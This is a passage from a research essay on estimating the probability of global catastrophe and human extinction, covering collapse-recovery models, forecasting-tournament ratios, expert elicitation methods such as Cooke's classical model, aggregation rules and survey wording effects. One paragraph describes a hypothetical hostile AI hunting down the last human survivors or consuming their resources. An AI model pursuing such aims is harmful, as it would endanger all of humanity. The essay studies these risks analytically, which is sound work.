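*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates repeated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Each civilisation uses up a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades and restarts with a fraction of the original stock. Civilisation is active for 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the future. How fast it uses resources and how much of the stock it recovers after a collapse usually matter most.

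In the "Living with the Land" future, a civilisation starts with a stock of 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy it restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years, and the cycle repeats. The civilisation is active for 384 years out of 1,000. If it recovered 20% of the original stock each time instead of 10%, it would be active for 480.

Blanco and colleagues make clear that those inputs are assumptions based on the stories behind each future. The model also can't estimate how likely recovery is, because every civilisation in it restarts after its dormant period. And it counts any civilisation with resources left as active, even one that most people would say had permanently collapsed. In "Living with the Land", for example, the civilisation keeps only a fifth of its technology at each collapse, and after the third it never regains even a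 fifth of what it started with.

There is even less evidence on whether a rebuilt society would keep its potential. Rodriguez left the question for later work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that recovery needn't restore today's institutions, provided people regain enough capacity for a viable future. They could still end up under a permanent dictatorship, and a death toll is little help in estimating how likely that is.

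### What the 2022 forecasts imply

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction separately. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely they think a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. The figures for all causes are from the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for single hazards are from Hadshar.

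| Hazard and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes, domain experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
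| Non-human causes, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |

Dividing one forecaster's probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe gives their probability of extinction given a catastrophe, as long as any extinction would involve a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The ratio of a group's medians may not match what a typical forecaster thinks, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 4%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 1%, a ratio of 10%. The forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 1% and 20%, with a median of 20%.

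With that caution, the ratios suggest that the two groups differ much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about what would follow one. The experts' median for an AI catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', but their ratio is only 1.4 times as high. For all causes together, the experts' ratio is 2.7 times as high. One likely reason is that experts attribute more of the total danger to AI, and both groups consider an AI catastrophe unusually likely to lead to extinction.

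The superforecasters' ratio for AI also rises with time, from 1% by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. They apparently expect later AI systems to be more capable of killing everyone, as well as more likely to cause a disaster.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's data differently and puts the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one occurs, causes extinction at 0.2% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts. The superforecasters' figure is lower than the 1.3% in the table because it is conditional on a more common event. That event's annual probability of 0.08% implies about a 6% chance by 2100, so it must include pandemics that kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

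### Why the step depends on the hazard

In answers Grilo collected, Metaculus forecasters in 2022 gave AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology each about a 9.6% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity this century. But the chance that such a disaster would go on to kill more than 95% was 75% for AI, 9% for synthetic biology and 4% for nuclear war. The order of the three makes sense, but the AI figure is suspect because it implies a 7.2% chance of AI killing that many people, while forecasters on the same site gave only 4.2% for all causes combined.

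An asteroid strikes once, and a nuclear war ends when the weapons or the people firing them are gone. Survivors then face hunger and cold, but nothing adapts to their attempts to escape. Non-human causes still have a higher ratio than nuclear war in the tournament, perhaps because an asteroid's destructive power isn't limited by the size of an arsenal, and one large enough to kill a tenth of humanity may be large enough to kill nearly everybody.

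A pathogen can spread to places that no bomb would target. But it needs hosts to carry it, so it may die out when travel stops, which gives isolated groups a good chance of surviving. Someone who kept releasing new pathogens would remove much of that protection.

A hostile AI could in principle search for survivors for as long as it took. The groups' fates would then not be independent, so 800 groups would help much less than q^n suggests. For the same reason, one commenter on Rodriguez's post expects most of the extinction risk from war to come from future arsenals that include billions of robots built to hunt people. Sceptics in the tournament argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that it might not need to look for them if it used up the resources people live on or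 cooled the planet to suit its machinery.

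## Structured expert elicitation and the combining of judgements

The probability that a hostile AI would hunt down the last survivors of a catastrophe cannot be estimated from historical records, so it has to come from somebody's judgement. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining such judgements. An analyst works closely with a small panel and asks the members to give reasons for their numbers, whereas an ordinary poll collects quick answers from many people.

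### From choosing experts to a final answer

Panels usually have four to ten members. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports that one outlier can easily distort the average of fewer than five people's judgements, and that members beyond the twelfth add very little. Studies have found no correlation between people's credentials and the quality of their judgements about uncertain facts, so the paper advises recruiting people who differ in specialism, age and experience rather than relying on reputation.

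Granger Morgan, an engineering professor who has run many elicitations, wants every major school of thought on the panel, even if the panel is then unrepresentative of the field. In his 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he explains that the aim is to find the range of responsible opinion. Choosing a panel this way makes its average harder to interpret, because a view held by one scientist in fifty may get one seat in eight.

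The analyst then has to define the quantity precisely enough that every expert answers the same question. "How many people will the deadliest epidemic of the next 30 years kill?" has a numerical answer, so an expert can give a range for it. "Will humanity go extinct by 2100?" is about a single event, and the expert's answer is already a probability. Hanea and colleagues suggest still asking for a lowest and highest probability, to make experts think about how they could be wrong. They suggest using only the best estimate afterwards, because there is no agreement on what a range around the probability of a one-off event means. They admit that researchers have hardly tested whether asking for a range helps.

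Training usually comes next, with practice questions in the same format as the real ones. A few hours of practice can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably. But Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study showing that training improves the results of a structured elicitation, apart from some work on undergraduates.

For a numerical quantity, experts usually give three quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and the 50% and 95% quantiles work the same way. Morgan illustrates an elicitation interview with a colleague's drive to the airport. The colleague first says it takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight and raises his maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan then asks for the shortest time and for the probabilities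 of some times in between, such as the chance that the drive takes less than 60 minutes (98%). Morgan leaves the best estimate until last, because people who start with one don't move far enough away from it.

Skipping such steps usually leads to overconfidence, which affects even physicists. For more than two decades, the recommended confidence intervals for the speed of light did not include the best value we now have.

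### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

In nearly all structured methods, experts first answer privately, so that a dominant person can't sway the others. The methods differ in what happens next.

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. After each round of questions, a facilitator sends the experts an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons. Experts with extreme answers have to defend them, and everyone can revise their answers. The panel is meant to converge on the right answer, but Beard and colleagues point out that some experts may converge just to avoid spoiling a neat result.

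The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government and does not aim for consensus among experts. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe two rounds of private estimates, separated by a discussion in which experts compare evidence and clear up misunderstandings about the question. The analyst then averages the second-round estimates. For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. For the probability of a single event, experts give only the first three, because a confidence level would be a probability of a probability.

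In his classical model, the mathematician Roger Cooke tests how well each expert states uncertainty and gives better performers more weight. The experts never see each other's answers and don't revise their own.

There is some evidence that discussion helps. When Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested IDEA on questions about natural resources in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), the group's pooled answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and the discussion round improved both. One drawback is that experts who have talked to each other no longer provide independent evidence. Discussion can also push a group towards the views of its most extreme members, especially if people start to identify with opposing camps. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show which protocol is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert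 Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a similar lack of evidence for almost every choice analysts must make.

### How Cooke's model sets the weights

Cooke tests experts with seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know. One panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

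An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of true answers should fall in the bottom bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the mismatch over N seed questions as

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the expected share for bin i and sᵢ is the actual share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. It is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

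An expert could score well on calibration with very wide ranges, so Cooke also rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst sets an overall range of possible values, and the expert's information score is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions, where rᵢ is the fraction of the overall range that bin i covers. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the calibration score is below a cut-off, the weight is zero.

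Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer ten seed questions. For every question, the overall range is 0 to 100 and all three give 50 as their median, so they differ only in how sure they are.

| Expert | 5% and 95% quantiles | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 and 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 56% |
| Ben | 40 and 60 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 44% |
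| Cal | 45 and 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.4% |

For Ann, D is 2 × [2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 8 ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time. Her information score is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2), or 0.55. Cal's score is more than three times as high, but six of the ten true answers fall outside ranges he thought had a 90% chance of containing them. His calibration score is so low that he has almost no influence, and with any cut-off above 0.0018 he has none.

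The weights then apply to the questions that matter. If Ann thinks there is a 4% chance that an epidemic will kill more than a billion people, Ben says 1% and Cal says 20%, the weighted average is 2.7%. With equal weights it would be 8.3%.

In Cooke's method, the analyst tries different cut-offs, treats each resulting weighted average as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose average scores highest on the seed questions. This often leaves experts who scored well with no weight.

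Cooke's model averages the experts' probabilities, and averaging their quantiles instead is a common mistake. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range, even though both think it is almost certainly wrong. On the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true value of 200.

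### Whether weighting beats a plain average

In early comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons gave his method an unfair advantage, because they scored both methods with his own formula and on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

Cooke and colleagues removed the first of these advantages by setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scoring the result on the rest. They averaged over every possible split, of which there are 45 with ten seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, with a combined score about 1.6 times as high on average. The improvement came entirely from narrower ranges. Calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights.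 Narrower ranges may justify that for most purposes, but I doubt they do for rare disasters, where overconfidence is the main danger. The seed questions also only check how often the truth falls in an expert's outer 5% on each side, so they barely test estimates of 1 in 1,000.

The evidence that experts differ in skill is stronger. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, shuffling should have little effect on the panel's scores. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Most of the experts did badly. Only 140 of the 530 had calibration scores above 5%, although most panels had at least one or two who did.

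Identifying the good experts with a handful of questions is much harder. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas a typical panel answers about ten seed questions. Related questions make detection harder still. If an unexpected recession changes the answers to questions about five countries, a good forecaster may get all five wrong because of one event. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this and found that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68% of them. In three real studies on political violence, conflict and the economy, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

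Nobody can set seed questions about human extinction, and skill at forecasting next year's AI benchmarks or epidemics may not carry over to forecasts for the end of the century. Beard and colleagues conclude that Cooke's model isn't well suited to estimating existential risk.

### Climate tipping points and ice sheets

Climate scientists have used elicitation to estimate the probability of changes unprecedented in modern times. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked 43 of them about five possible shifts: a reorganisation of Atlantic Ocean currents, a change in the El Niño cycle, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability, instead of a single number, for three ranges of warming by 2200 (less than 2°C, 2–4°C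 and 4–8°C).

*The odds of tipping* (2009), a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), gives the chance that at least one of the five would happen as one in six for 2–4°C and 56% for more than 4°C. Kriegler and colleagues describe such figures as conservative lower bounds, but the press release doesn't make this clear. Suppose each of the five has at least a 10% chance. The minimum chance that one or more will happen is then 10% if they always happen together, 41% if they are independent, and 50% if no two can happen together. A cautious analyst who doesn't know how they are related can therefore only say "at least 10%".

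The experts disagreed a lot. Some expected no change in El Niño even with intense warming. But almost all gave a better than even chance that the Greenland ice sheet would melt if warming passed 4°C.

Researchers have used Cooke's model to combine expert judgements about ice sheets. A 2018 panel, whose results Bamber and colleagues published in 2019, had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues tested its weights using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received all the weight with some sets and none with others. The panel may still have produced a better answer than equal weights would have, but which experts received weight depended heavily on which seed questions were used. In an earlier study, Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts the same question twice, two years apart, to see whose answers were stable.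 Beard and colleagues object that an expert may change an answer for good reasons, such as new evidence.

None of these studies estimates how many people would die. The 56% applies only if warming exceeds 4°C. If that has a 10% chance of happening, the scenario adds less than 6 percentage points to the risk of a tipping point. Estimating the resulting risk of extinction or permanent collapse would take several more steps. Losing a whole ice sheet could also take centuries, during which people could move and adapt.

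### Epidemics and biological attack

Elicitations about disease come closer to global catastrophe, but few exist. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease for the probability of a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists had little practice with probabilities and disputed whether such a disease was possible. Manheim reminded them that other natural events can be catastrophic, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease couldn't be, and asked what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful answers that roughly agreed. One still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it.

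Manheim's questions made the specialists consider a possibility they had dismissed, as a good interviewer's questions should. But the questions also showed which answer he thought unreasonable, so they may have influenced some of the specialists' agreement. The specialists refused to be quoted because they thought even discussing such an event could damage their reputations. If so, public statements by experts in this field probably understate what they privately believe.

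A confidential 2006 study of biological attack used Cooke's model, with 12 experts and 12 seed questions, to estimate dose-response curves, which show how likely a given dose of an agent is to harm a person. These curves help estimate how many people an attack would hurt, but not how likely an attack is.

A billion deaths would be about 12% of humanity, just enough to meet the 2022 forecasting tournament's definition of a global catastrophe if they happened within five years. To turn an answer to Manheim's question into a probability of extinction, a forecaster would still have to multiply it by the chance that such a disease goes on to kill nearly everyone else. That chance is roughly 0.2%, based on the superforecasters' medians for natural pathogens. In 2020 Beard and colleagues knew of no Delphi study that had quantified existential risk. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report came closer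 than most, with workshops and a literature review, but it had no repeated rounds of estimates.

### Morgan's cautions

There may be a good reason for this gap. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, argues that elicitation makes sense only when someone has knowledge that helps predict the answer. Many experts know a lot about a subject but cannot forecast it. Morgan is most doubtful about questions that depend on how individuals and societies behave. By this standard, ice sheets are a reasonable topic, while nuclear war and the control of advanced AI are much more doubtful. But governments still have to make decisions about them, and need estimates whether or not they ask experts.

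Morgan also warns against using words instead of numbers. When members of a US Environmental Protection Agency science advisory committee put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they would accept for it varied by a factor of 10,000. Some members' probabilities for "likely" overlapped with others' for "not likely".

Elicitation can also become an excuse for not doing research, although even a careful elicitation produces no new observations. Morgan insists that it is neither cheap nor easy, and that it should build on the best available studies when a decision can't wait for better ones.

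He generally advises against combining experts' judgements, which is awkward for anyone who wants a single probability. If one expert thinks an ice sheet is stable and another thinks it is collapsing, an average of their estimates may represent nobody's view. He would show decision-makers the whole range. Averaging is especially risky when the average is then used in a nonlinear calculation, such as converting an annual risk into a century risk.

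### Combining estimates that conflict

Some decisions need a single number. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.2%. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). It is 0.0047, which converts back to a probability of 0.47%.

The highest of these results is 15 times the lowest, although the forecasters are the same. The three rules respond to different people.

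| Rule | Result | If the lowest estimate falls to 0.000001% | If the highest rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 7.2% | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.47% | 0.12% | 0.60% |

Averaging the five forecasts treats them as rival theories, each with a one in five chance of being right. The 30% forecast therefore contributes 6 percentage points, or 83% of the mean. The mean hardly changes whether the most optimistic forecaster says one in 100,000 or one in 100 million.

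Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. This makes sense if the forecasters are all estimating the same quantity and their errors are independent, with a tenfold overestimate as likely as a tenfold underestimate. The errors then tend to cancel. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, which is not true when the probabilities are averaged. But a single zero makes the result zero. If Manheim had used this rule, the combined estimate for a billion deaths would have been zero because one specialist called that outcome impossible.

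The median requires the fewest assumptions about the forecasters. It suits a group that may include careless forecasters or people trying to influence the result, because making an extreme estimate more extreme doesn't change it. However, it also ignores how far away the other estimates are. A median of 1% would stay at 1% even if the top two forecasters both said 99%.

The mean is usually the right choice for a decision based on expected loss. Expected loss is probability times damage, so if each of the five forecasters has an equal chance of being right, the overall expected loss is the average of the expected losses their forecasts imply. Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, and a safeguard that costs 3 units would prevent it. With the mean, the expected loss is 7.2 units, so the safeguard is worth buying. Somebody who used the median would expect to lose 1 unit and turn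 the safeguard down, even though there is a 40% chance that the true risk is 5% or more.

Even somebody who prefers the geometric mean's assumptions should expect a loss well above 0.47 units. Five forecasters who disagree this much give only a rough estimate of the centre, with a standard error of about 1.8 in log odds, or a factor of six in the odds in either direction. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the average probability is about 2%, four times the geometric mean, because the high possibilities raise the average by more than the low ones reduce it.

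Real disputes can be wider still. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza more dangerous, one by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby and the other by Ron Fouchier. Both used the same simple model, but their results differ by a factor of more than 10 million. The arithmetic mean of two numbers that far apart is about half the higher one, while the geometric mean is more than 3,000 times smaller than it. No averaging rule can give a decision-maker a useful estimate here. It would be better to find out which inputs the researchers disagree about.

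All three rules can also mislead when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people both start from a 1% base rate, and each finds separate evidence that raises their own estimate to 5%. All three rules give a combined estimate of 5%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify about 21%. If both people had read the same paper, 5% would be right. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes a related result, that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces one that is too spread out. It also describes several ways to correct this, and reports that there is no accepted theory of how to combine experts' predictions. Many of the people who publish estimates of existential risk have seen each other's, so I would be wary of a correction that makes the combined estimate more extreme.

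The mean's dependence on the highest estimate is still a weakness. Anyone can raise the mean by claiming 90%, and with equal weights the result depends on who was invited. The remedy is to argue about the weights. If the forecaster who says 30% is given a 5% chance of being right instead of 20%, and the remaining 95% is split equally among the others, the mean falls from 7.2% to 2.9%. To get it below 1%, a decision-maker would have to distrust the 5% forecaster as well.

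## Large expert surveys and the effect of wording

People who answer large surveys usually get no training or feedback, so the wording of a question affects their answers more than it affects those of a structured panel.

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom circulated a questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19% from all causes and 5% from superintelligent AI. The poll was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. Aird weights this survey ten times as heavily as one person's estimate.

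A 2021 survey asked 44 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. The question had no end date, and the median answer was 30%, six times the 2008 figure. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that the 2008 question was narrower, covering only extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI, but doubts that this explains the whole gap.

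### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It got 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six conferences and journals, offered them $50 and didn't mention risk in the invitation. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ* on its methods.

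Each respondent in 2023 got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
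| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| If high-level machine intelligence exists, its long-run impact is extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, and the answers don't suggest that AI researchers consider the danger negligible. But the median and mean probabilities were higher for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction caused by AI advances in general. This is logically inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause probably helped respondents imagine the outcome.

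The last question should get a higher probability than the first, because it assumes that the technology exists and counts any extremely bad result, but its mean is little more than half as high. Respondents to the last question had to divide 100% between outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, so giving more probability to disaster meant giving less to other outcomes. Those who got the first question gave a single number, without having to assign probabilities to the alternatives.

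None of the four questions measures extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents wrote about other outcomes, so anyone who quotes the 5% as a risk of extinction overstates what respondents were asked.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which is some evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to take part.

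The wording of questions about dates matters even more. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people. Others gave the probability that this would happen by fixed dates. These are two ways of describing the same belief, but the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) described the same kind of effect in the 2016 survey. In both surveys, the researchers averaged the two versions because they didn't know which was more accurate.

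Respondents also put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every *task* by 2047, but put the same chance on every *occupation* only by 2116. It is hard to see how machines could do every task but not every job, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. People may have answered the occupations question after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which could have made full automation seem further away. Researchers from the same population gave both dates, yet someone who expects such machines in 2047 has much more reason to worry about extinction by 2100 than someone who expects them in 2116.

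### Nuclear war and the size of the disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risk, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for a study published in 2024. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

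In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 1.83% probability to a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 that killed more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster should have the higher probability. The tournament's extra five years don't explain the difference. At the annual rate implied by its medians, they account for only about a third of a percentage point, leaving 1.5% for the much larger war.

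The two groups of superforecasters were different people who answered about two years apart, so individual forecasters may not have been inconsistent. Still, the comparison suggests scope neglect, the tendency to respond to the kind of disaster described and pay little attention to its size. Someone who reads "nuclear catastrophe" may picture the same war whether the threshold is 10 million deaths or 800 million.

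### The 2026 expert panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people answer new questions every few weeks. When it launched in 2025, the panel had 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about global catastrophe, defined as in the tournament.

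The median expert gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 10% by 2100. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 5%. Both 2100 figures are at most half the domain experts' medians in the 2022 tournament. AI has advanced a lot since then, so it would be odd if experts had simply become less worried. The panel is a different set of people, which probably explains much of the drop.

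The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives estimates for different rates of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
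| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts' median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

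Another study published in June 2026 produced much higher estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but the study's definition of "catastrophe" included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about a similarly low threshold, an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Members of the two groups could therefore hold the same views even though headlines about their forecasts seem to conflict.

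### A vote share mistaken for a probability

The panel's estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 falls between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, as it should. A proper check of whether these estimates are consistent would require the panel's probability for each pace of progress. The institute's first report on the panel, in 2025, appeared to provide these, giving a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

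Forecasters were actually estimating what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, so they were forecasting other people's opinions. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of members to read the evidence differently and choose "rapid". The forecaster's correct answer for "rapid" is 23%, even though they think there is no chance of rapid progress. Similarly, a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

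Readers pointed out the problem in online comments, and the institute corrected the wording within weeks. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. Readers can't recover the scenario probabilities from the vote shares without knowing how much each forecaster expected the panel to disagree. Asking about opinions was still reasonable, because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly and a vote at least gives the question an answer.

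### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. In another version, respondents saw the chances of some other events first: 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. (Some accounts of the study give 1 in 30 million.)

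Both answers are hard to believe. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets alone at 1 in a million over a century, so 1 in 15 million is too low for all causes unless his estimate for the best-understood hazard on his list is far too high. That figure is also suspiciously close to the rarest example respondents saw. This looks like anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it. But percentages may anchor people too, because they suggest a scale from 1 to 99.

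Rounding also makes these estimates less reliable. The public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from nuclear war was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050. If the risk were constant, 1% over the first eight years would mean about 3.5% by 2050. Many people probably wanted to say "very unlikely" and chose the smallest whole number above zero both times.

The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament, one reader argues that the format alone would have a large effect, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections, so "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in 1,000" sounds high. Another reader expects the examples to matter more and suggests testing this by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another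 group common examples, such as a die landing on five, as odds.

Nobody knows how far the effect extends to experts. A staff member at the institute thought it was probably smaller in the tournament, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. For example, asking for odds might lower superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100 would then become 1 in 100,000, and the experts' 6% would become about 1 in 170,000, making the experts the more optimistic group.

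AI Impacts doubts that its respondents mean something tiny when they write 5%. Someone who thought the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who hadn't. The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median was also 5% before the format changed. The answers from people who had thought a lot about the subject are better evidence. These people have presumably come across other rare risks, so if a few examples were enough to bring an estimate down to one in millions, their estimates should be lower than other respondents'. However, people who find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

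### Eliciting very small probabilities

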